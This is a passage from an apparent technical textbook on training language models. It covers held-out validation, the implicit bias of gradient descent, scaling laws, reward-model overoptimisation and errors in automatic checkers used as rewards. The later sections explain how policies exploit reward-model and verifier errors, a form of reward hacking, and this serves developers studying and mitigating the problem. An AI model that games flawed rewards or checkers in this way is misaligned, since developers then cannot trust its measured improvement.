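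In the 2016 experiment by Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues described earlier, the image networks that learned random labels behaved like such a table. Yet networks of the same design do well on new photographs when the training labels are correct. This was a problem for the usual theory of learning, which explained success on new data by limits on what a type of model can fit. If a model couldn't have fitted arbitrary labels, fitting the real ones is evidence that it found a real pattern. If a network can fit any labels, fitting the real ones isn't evidence of that, so the explanation has to involve which settings training reaches, out of the many that fit. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys the most popular candidate, that gradient descent itself tends to reach settings that work on new data.

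Developers of language models can partly avoid the problem by using each piece of text only once. Every batch is then new to the model, so its gradient matches the gradient for unseen text from the same source, apart from random error. But the supply of good text is limited. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) measured the value of repeated text by training models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and testing them on held-out documents. The benefit of repetition levelled off. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the paper's fitted formula implies that three extra passes through the data are worth about two fresh copies of it, and endless repetition about four. The ceiling is lower for larger models. These figures are rough because the constants in the formula have wide margins of error.

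### Held-out data and early stopping

The standard way to detect overfitting is to keep some data out of training:

1. Before training, set aside perhaps 10 per cent of the examples as a validation set and another 10 per cent as a test set. Keep related examples together, so that two scans of the same patient, or two copies of an article, don't end up on different sides.
2. Train on the rest. At regular intervals, compute the loss on the validation set without updating the parameters, and save a copy of the model whenever that loss reaches a new low.
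3. Stop when a set number of checks, such as ten, have passed without a new low, and go back to the best saved copy.
4. Use the validation set to choose the step size, the size of the model and anything else that needs choosing.
5. Measure the final choice once on the test set.

In the earlier example of two targets, the trainer couldn't see when the true loss began to rise. Here the training loss is the proxy, and the validation loss is a separate estimate of the true loss, so the trainer can use it to detect the rise. The wait in step 3 is necessary because the validation loss also goes up and down by chance.

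The test set is necessary because the model with the best validation score may have scored that well partly by luck, like the best of the randomly altered copies described earlier.

The trainer also has to choose a validation score for deciding when to stop training. Cross-entropy can rise while accuracy is still improving, because a few confident mistakes can add more to the loss than many small gains take away. Accuracy is a reasonable choice if only the final answers matter, although it is noisier. Cross-entropy is better if people will use the probabilities, for example to decide which scans a doctor should check.

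Held-out data can't reveal an error that it shares with the training data. If the same raters labelled both sets, a model that copies their mistakes will score well on both. Similarly, a spam filter trained and validated on last year's email may do badly on this year's.

### Which of the many fits the search finds

When many settings fit the data equally well, the search method can determine which one the trainer gets. For example, a model that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ might have a single training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Any pair of parameters that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. The loss always has the same slope for both parameters, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount and keeps the difference between them fixed. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). For a new case with inputs 1 and −1, the first solution predicts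 0 and the second predicts 3, a difference that comes entirely from the starting point.

To find out whether gradient descent matters in the same way for neural networks, researchers compare it with drawing all the parameters at random until a draw happens to fit the training data. If most of the settings that fit also work on new data, these random draws should do as well as gradient descent. This idea is known as the volume hypothesis. (It concerns draws from scratch, unlike the guesses near a pretrained model described earlier.)

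Experiments conflict on whether random draws do as well on new data as gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the two main ones. Chiang and colleagues found that random draws did about as well as gradient descent, and that they did better in wider networks (those with more units per layer). Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in that set-up. In their own experiments, random draws did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent. Extra depth (more layers) hurt both methods, but Peleg and Hein were cautious about that result because it goes against most other evidence.

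Alexander and colleagues tried to settle the matter by proof in a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. In their experiments, the table has 25 entries and there are 15 measurements, so many different tables fit the measurements. The true table has a simple structure, called rank one, in which every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The model builds its table by multiplying several matrices, which correspond to a network's layers.

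Random draws provably get worse as the width grows, until they do no better than a single draw that ignores the data. In a very wide model, each entry of the table is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and knowing 15 combinations of them reveals nothing about the other ten. Earlier work proved that gradient descent from a small random start recovers the table well in a two-layer model without non-linear steps, at any width, if the measurements are suitable, so gradient descent is necessary in at least this case.

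Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because the directions the matrices stretch most come to dominate. Most draws from a deep model therefore have the right structure, and the measurements determine the rest. The chance that a draw fits the measurements but gets the table wrong falls at least as fast as 1/depth. Alexander and colleagues saw both effects in small experiments.

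The depth result depends on the true table having rank one, which is also the rank that deep random products produce. The proof doesn't show that depth would help if the true table had a different structure. The two theorems also use slightly different methods of drawing random matrices. The width theorem covers only some kinds of network unit and excludes ReLU, the common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

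For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove something more favourable to random draws. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain the data, and the trainer picks at random from all the settings of a larger network, of width *W* and depth *D*, that fit *n* training examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error rate on new cases is then very likely to be at most:

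wdWD/n

The larger network has roughly *W*²*D* parameters, so a bound based on its full size would be much worse when the small network is much narrower. The proof compares how much of the parameter space good and bad settings occupy. A large network can contain the small one with its spare units switched off, and most of the other parameters can then take any value, so one small solution corresponds to a huge region of good settings. A bad setting can fit the data only by chance. A network that is wrong on 1 per cent of cases has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of fitting 1,000 random examples, and about a 2 in 10^44 chance of fitting 10,000.

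This helps explain the results with random labels. If no small network explains the labels, there is no large region of good settings, and the theorem gives no guarantee. If a small network does explain them, most of the networks that fit the data give the same answers as that network on nearly all new cases. Madhow and Wang show that this can hold even when some of the labels are corrupted and the network must fit them too. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their bound is roughly that share times the width, so with 1 per cent of the labels wrong and a width of 100 or more, it no longer guarantees anything.

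The two papers don't contradict each other on width, because the bound in *Deep lifts* also gets worse if the width grows while the number of examples stays the same. The bound gets worse with depth too, but bounds can be loose, so this doesn't rule out the improvement in the matrix problem. Nobody could train a large network with random draws, and Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic. The theorems show that a network's design can account for much of its success on new data, but they don't show how much it accounts for in the networks people use.

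### From next-token loss to useful skills

A low loss on held-out text may be a poor guide to what a language model can do. Users want correct answers and working code, but the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, is an average over all tokens. Most of those tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum. Raising the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the mean loss by 0.002, and slightly better guesses about commas could lower it just as much. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a common way of predicting performance from loss assumes this average is enough for every task.

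A small change in loss can also produce a large change in skill. If all 20 tokens of an answer have to be right, a model that gets each one right with probability 0.90 succeeds 12 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 36 per cent at 0.95 and 82 per cent at 0.99.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as the pretraining loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, changed direction or got worse. The choice of validation text could also change which training data looked better. On a test of conversational questions, the ranking of models trained on two collections of web text reversed when the validation text changed from web pages to computer code. But some of the irregularity may come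 from the measurements. One set of models showed no trend on a test of yes-or-no questions because their losses covered too narrow a range, and the trend became clearer in models with a wider range.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic about prediction, though they do it without the loss. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that links accuracy *Q* to the amount of computation *C*:

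−ln Q = A/C^α

*A* and α are constants for each benchmark, and for multiple-choice tests *Q* is adjusted for guessing. If each tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side, accuracy rises from 37 per cent to 61, then 78, then 88. When Krajewski and colleagues used smaller runs to predict larger ones, this formula had an average relative error of 2.0 per cent. Predicting the loss first and then the accuracy gave errors of 6.4 to 6.7 per cent, depending on the formula. Loss and accuracy were closely related in their models, but small errors in the predicted loss became larger errors in the predicted accuracy. When fitting their formula, they left out runs that scored barely above chance, and it applies only to a fixed mixture of training data. Models trained on web text alone stayed close to chance in mathematics and code.

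Training data seems to matter most for the link between loss and skill. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 saved models by task loss, the loss on the correct answers to test questions, rather than by accuracy. Models trained on the same data with the same pretraining loss had nearly the same task loss, even when their designs were very different. Changing the data substantially shifted the relationship between pretraining loss and task loss. Task loss also kept following its curve on a set of science questions where the model's accuracy never rose above chance, so it can show progress before accuracy does. Qin and colleagues likewise found that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmarks, including for models trained on repeated or paraphrased text.

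This is compatible with the figure of 39 per cent, because two models with the same loss can have the same skill even if skill doesn't rise along a simple curve as the loss falls. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this when they compare model designs by loss alone, with the data held fixed. They also show that such a comparison can go wrong because small models are very sensitive to the step size and other training settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not see the regular relation between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. A trainer who tries only a few combinations may choose a design because it happened to get better settings.

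The link between pretraining loss and task performance is weaker in some specialised fields. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that the pretraining loss of chemical models fell steadily with more data, parameters or computation, but their performance varied widely from task to task. It suggests regularly testing saved models on a small validation set from the target task.

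### A lower loss can make a worse starting point

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, and they care about how good the model is afterwards. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The value that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best model after fine-tuning, and some models with similar pretraining losses ended up with different accuracies on reasoning tasks.

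*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes that a better predictor is coverage, the probability the pretrained model gives to good answers. This fits the earlier finding that a policy can't learn much from rewards if it almost never succeeds. The paper's theory also suggests a reason pretraining works as well as it does: learning to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect, and does so faster than it improves cross-entropy on new text.

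Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. It performed about as well as a copy trained on half as much text.

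Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. They trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. Past a certain point, this extra damage outweighed the gain from more pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size produced the same pattern.

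A simplified linear model shows how this can happen. It learns features of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength *s* lowers the pretraining loss by *s*², but noise can then damage that feature, which adds *cs* to the loss after noise, where *c* depends on the amount of noise and the size of the model. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss after noise only if *s* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1, a feature of strength 3 lowers this loss by 6, and one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Because the model learns the weak features last, stopping training earlier would have made it more robust.

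It isn't clear how much this matters for larger models. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B, which is about seven times as large as OLMo-1B, when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The saved copies of OLMo-1B also came from a single run whose step size was falling, so they differed in step size as well as in the amount of training text. The experiments with smaller models removed that difference, and the effect still appeared on several tasks, though not all. Fine-tuning with a smaller step size reduces the damage but can stop the model from learning the new task properly. A trainer with several saved copies can fine-tune each one briefly and compare them on validation examples from the new task, since the copy with the lowest pretraining loss may not perform best after fine-tuning.

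## How far to optimise against a learned reward model

Fine-tuning on examples only works if somebody can write the examples. For tone, helpfulness and most kinds of writing, developers instead train the policy against a reward model. This improves the policy at first, but training for too long leads to overoptimisation, so they have to decide when to stop.

### From choices to scores

A rater reads two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The reward model, usually a language model with an added output for a single number, gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the two scores into the probability that the rater picks A:

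Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives a 50 per cent probability that the rater prefers A when the two scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by 1 and 95 per cent when A leads by 3. The loss is again the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. If A leads by 1 and the rater picked A, the loss is 0.31. Its slope is −0.27 with respect to A's score and +0.27 with respect to B's, so a gradient descent step moves the scores further apart. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31 and a step brings the scores closer together.

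When seven raters in ten prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how often raters prefer A rather than how much better A is. A small improvement that everybody notices produces a bigger gap than a large one that most people miss.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score has no effect on the result. The scores are also reliable only for answers similar to those raters compared.

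### How far the policy has moved

The further a policy moves from its starting point, the less its outputs resemble the ones that raters compared. The usual measure of this movement is the KL divergence. If π₀(*y*) is the starting policy's probability for output *y* and π(*y*) the trained policy's, then:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. If training raises "Canberra" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers "Sydney" from 0.3 to 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It rises far less than the chi-squared divergence when a rare output becomes common. Making a one-in-10,000 output certain gives a chi-squared divergence of 9,999 but a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats.

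A trainer can optimise against a reward model without changing any parameters. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from the policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the original policy is:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation ranks every possible answer by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank *u* of a random answer is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of *n* has a rank density of *nu*^(*n*−1), because the other *n* − 1 answers must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*). For the best of *n*, the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

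The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000, and 10.0 for 60,000. Past the first few samples, multiplying the number of samples by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their example, a policy gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. The best of 16 samples is almost always the good answer, which roughly doubles that answer's probability. The KL divergence is therefore about 0.69, and more samples cannot raise it beyond that. The formula's derivation assumes that the same answer practically never turns up twice, which is reasonable when the prompt asks for an essay but not when it asks for a short fact, such as the capital of Australia.

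### The gold reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work builds on, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge thousands of policies would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

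The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the errors reduce it. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small *d*.

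The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Gao and colleagues show the coefficients only as graphs, so this example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = 5, but reaching that point would take nearly 200 billion samples. Because *d* grows so slowly with the number of samples, best-of-*n* is hard to over-optimise. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about doubled *d*.

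For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β*d*. Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the models got larger. Even a small fall in β moves the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The fits for the proxy reward were much worse, so a trainer can't reliably tell from the proxy's curve how much of the rise reflects real improvement.

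Several of the other results matter for anyone planning a training run:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Going over 2,000 comparisons four times gave a validation loss of 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
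- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain. A KL budget that suits one method therefore says little about the other.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

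The gold model has errors too. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data. It leaves out the gap between human raters' choices and what people really want, which is also present in real training.

Other sources report the same general shape. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as the recurring pattern in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In place of the gold reward, the paper measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence,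 but a quadratic in *d* did about as well, so the evidence for the curve's exact formula is weak.

### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose that the gain in gold reward grows in proportion to √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget (the largest KL divergence the trainer allows). Under this rule, the smaller of ln *M* and *K* limits the gain, and raising only the larger one has no effect.

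The proof of the upper bound assumes a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction *p* of them is relevant. The base policy picks a relevant answer without using any information about the rewards, and the new policy picks one using the comparisons. Let Δ be the difference between their average gold rewards.

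The limit from the budget uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity *f* under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^*f* under the old one. Let *f* be *t* times the answer's gold reward above the mean, where *t* is any positive number. Under the base policy the reward is a random draw from the bell curve, for which the average of e^*f* is e^(*t*²σ²/2). This gives:

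tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by *t* and choosing the *t* that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2*K*)/σ, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*).

The limit from the data comes from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the mean. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared answer could do no better than pick the best of about 2*pM* draws, and the same kind of calculation limits that to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)). Together:

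Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 1 per cent, the logarithm is 8.7, so a KL budget above 8.7 nats can't raise the ceiling beyond 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Nobody knows *p* for real prompts, though, so the formula is a better guide to how a budget should grow with the data than to how large it should be.

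A policy can get close to this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2*M*) answers, or 774 when *M* is 300,000 comparisons, and compare every pair once, which ranks them all. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. They prove that the same growth rate holds when raters sometimes choose the worse answer, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The proxy in this construction can't cause overoptimisation. It scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets the average score rather than a high one. A trained network isn't guaranteed to do this. The upper bound also covers bad proxies, but it only limits how high the gold reward can go and doesn't predict when that reward will fall.

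Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, optimised against the proxy by best-of-*n*, and recorded the highest average gold gain at any *n*. They repeated this for ten dataset sizes from 600 comparisons upwards.

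A straight line in √ln *M* explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peak gains when the labels were clean, and about 95 to 96 per cent when enough noise was added to flip a third of them. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted far worse. But for the smallest proxy, ln *M* without the square root fitted just as well. Over this range √ln *M* only goes from 2.5 to 3.6, and the two curves have nearly the same shape. The evidence for the square root was clearer for the two larger proxies with clean labels. We can safely conclude that returns diminish very fast, but it is less certain that the square root is exactly right.

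Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln *M* from 3.21 to 3.55, or about 11 per cent. The gain may rise by a different percentage, because the fitted line also has a constant. But on any such line, going from 600 to 30,000 comparisons delivers two thirds of the improvement available between 600 and 300,000, and buying the other 270,000 human labels delivers the remaining third.

The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-*n* and tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 sampled answers a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Neither method changes the policy's parameters, so both can only choose among answers that the original policy already produces. Gradient training can make the policy produce answers that would never appear in 8,192 samples, where a reward model is least reliable. Applying the rule to gradient training is therefore an inference. It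 is plausible for the upper bound, because the proof doesn't depend on how the trainer arrived at the policy. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### When a few errors are enormous

The limit of σ√(2*K*) assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, under which very high rewards are extremely rare. Large errors in a reward model might be more common than a bell curve implies. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask what happens if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* increases. Formally, for every positive *t*, e^(*tx*) × Pr(error > *x*) grows without limit as *x* does.

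Suppose the average proxy reward is 0, and for large *x* a fraction 1/*x*³ of outputs score above *x*. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Rarer, higher-scoring outputs can achieve the same rise with less divergence. Only one output in 10^18 scores above a million, but producing such outputs once in 100,000 times also adds 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take 50 nats.

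Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, it can hardly rise in these policies, because they are so close to the original. A KL penalty doesn't rule them out, since there is almost no divergence to penalise. Kwa and colleagues add that training need not find these policies, and that the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together.

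Optimising against the proxy is much safer when its errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the errors and the true reward follow bell curves with equal variance, a formula by Gao and colleagues implies that half of any rise in the proxy is real on average. Such errors waste effort but never make the gold reward fall. The gold reward did fall in their experiments, so the errors there must have been heavy-tailed or related to the quality of the answer.

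Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked like a bell curve, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, using a method for attacking language models. Producing the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

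If the tails are light, the error's dependence on true quality is the likelier reason for the fall. In a simple example, true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the mediocre answers in between it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality. Yet among answers with a proxy reward above 6, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one, because a mediocre answer needs a lucky error of only about three standard deviations, whereas an excellent one has to be six standard deviations better than average.

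Capping the reward removes heavy tails altogether. This is a sensible precaution when a very high score is more likely to be an error than a very good answer, but it does harm when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. If a trading program's reward is capped, for example, training does not favour an enormous gain over a large one. If the reward also has a lower limit, training does not favour a large loss over a ruinous one either.

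### Remedies, by evidence and cost

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | No better than stopping early in tests by Gao and colleagues; fails in theory if errors are heavy-tailed | Running the starting policy on every output |
| Stopping early | Avoids the fall if the trainer can find the peak | Trusted ratings of several saved policies |
| Ensemble of reward models | Reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it | Training and running several reward models |
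| Pessimistic scoring | Proofs under conditions on the data, and some experiments | An estimate of uncertainty; good but unusual answers lose out |
| Fresh labels from the current policy | A formula that predicts a large benefit but rests on untested assumptions | New ratings in every round |

A KL penalty changes the training objective to the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy. The policy that maximises this objective, given by Beirami and colleagues, multiplies each output's original probability by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 7.4 when λ = 1 and by 55 when λ = 0.5.

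In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. The penalty made training level off sooner, at a point the trainer could also have reached by stopping early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on other training settings. PPO's built-in limit on how far each update can move from a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why. The type of penalty also matters. The chi-squared penalty tested by Laidlaw and colleagues did raise the true reward, though they used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength.

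Early stopping works as it does with a validation set, except that trusted raters compare each saved copy's answers with the starting policy's. Saving copies at equal intervals in *d* is sensible because the curves are smooth in *d*. The ratings have to cover many prompts, because the gold score for a single prompt fluctuates, as it did for the riddle. Of the five remedies, this one relies least on theory, but it only finds the best point on the path training took, and that point may not be very good.

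An ensemble consists of several reward models trained from different random starts or on different samples of the data. Suppose five of them score an ordinary good answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0. If the trainer uses the lowest score instead, the good answer scores higher, 0.9 against 0.1. Taking the minimum is one form of pessimistic scoring, which lowers an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. This moves a trained reward model towards the ideal proxy of Aouad and colleagues, in which an answer without evidence never looks attractive.

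Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation, but according to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also cite a proof that, if the data cover good answers well enough, training on a pessimistic reward model can succeed where training on an ordinary one fails. Neither method helps with an error that all the reward models share. If the raters liked long answers, all the models will score long answers higher, and their agreement will look like certainty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a direct correction for length, which didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

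Fresh labels deal with the cause of the problem, which is that the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared. The trainer optimises for a while, collects comparisons of the new policy's answers, trains a new reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds of length *d*/*k* and adding up their reinforcement learning curve over the rounds:

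gain = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Splitting the distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the gain. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak gain was 1.79 at *d* = 4.5, and two rounds over the same distance would raise it to about 3.0. That is probably an overestimate, because the formula assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β as the first and that the distances add up. The formula also can't hold for large *k*, because the curve it is based on doesn't hold for very short rounds.

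There is a separate reason to expect fresh labels to help. Aouad and colleagues' upper bound assumes that the trainer chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards. Comparisons of an improved policy's answers break that assumption, because they concentrate on answers that are better than average. The diminishing returns of √ln *M* therefore need not apply to them. A trainer with money for 300,000 comparisons may do better to collect them over several rounds than to collect them all before training starts, though nobody has yet measured by how much. However, fresh labels from the same raters would still reflect a shared preference for long answers.

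## Using an automatic checker as the reward

For some tasks, developers can replace raters with an automatic checker, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests for code. The policy then learns from pass-or-fail marks, usually through GRPO. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and many assumed such rewards would be hard to game. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes, either by marking a wrong output right (a false positive) or a right output wrong (a false negative).

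### Where the errors come from

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. Even with a correct key, the checker has to find the final answer in the model's text and decide whether it matches. Checkers that use fixed rules for this mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On mathematics, at least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14 per cent of right answers on average. On general science questions they reject 42 to 65 per cent. The rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the key.

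Unit tests more often produce false positives, because they try a program on only a few inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 29 per cent. Asking a language model to write the missing tests can produce false negatives. In another audit, 62 per cent of such tests were defective and rejected the correct solution.

Proof checkers are stricter. Lean, a language for formal mathematics, comes with a program that verifies every step of a proof. But the program can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If the translation accidentally makes the statement trivial, a valid proof of it doesn't solve that problem.

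Language models used as judges to mark answers tend to accept answers they should reject. Zhao and colleagues, whose results the survey includes, tested judges on responses with no real content and found average false-positive rates of 81 per cent for one Llama judge and 6 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Judges make similar mistakes, so using several helps less than one might expect. A panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

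What counts as an error also depends on the goal. If the trainer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached by a flawed argument is a false positive. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that judged whole solutions agreed with a final-answer checker on 85 to 90 per cent of them. Some of the disagreements were solutions that the checker accepted and the teacher rejected, as expected from a checker that mainly checks the last line.

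### How random errors weaken the signal

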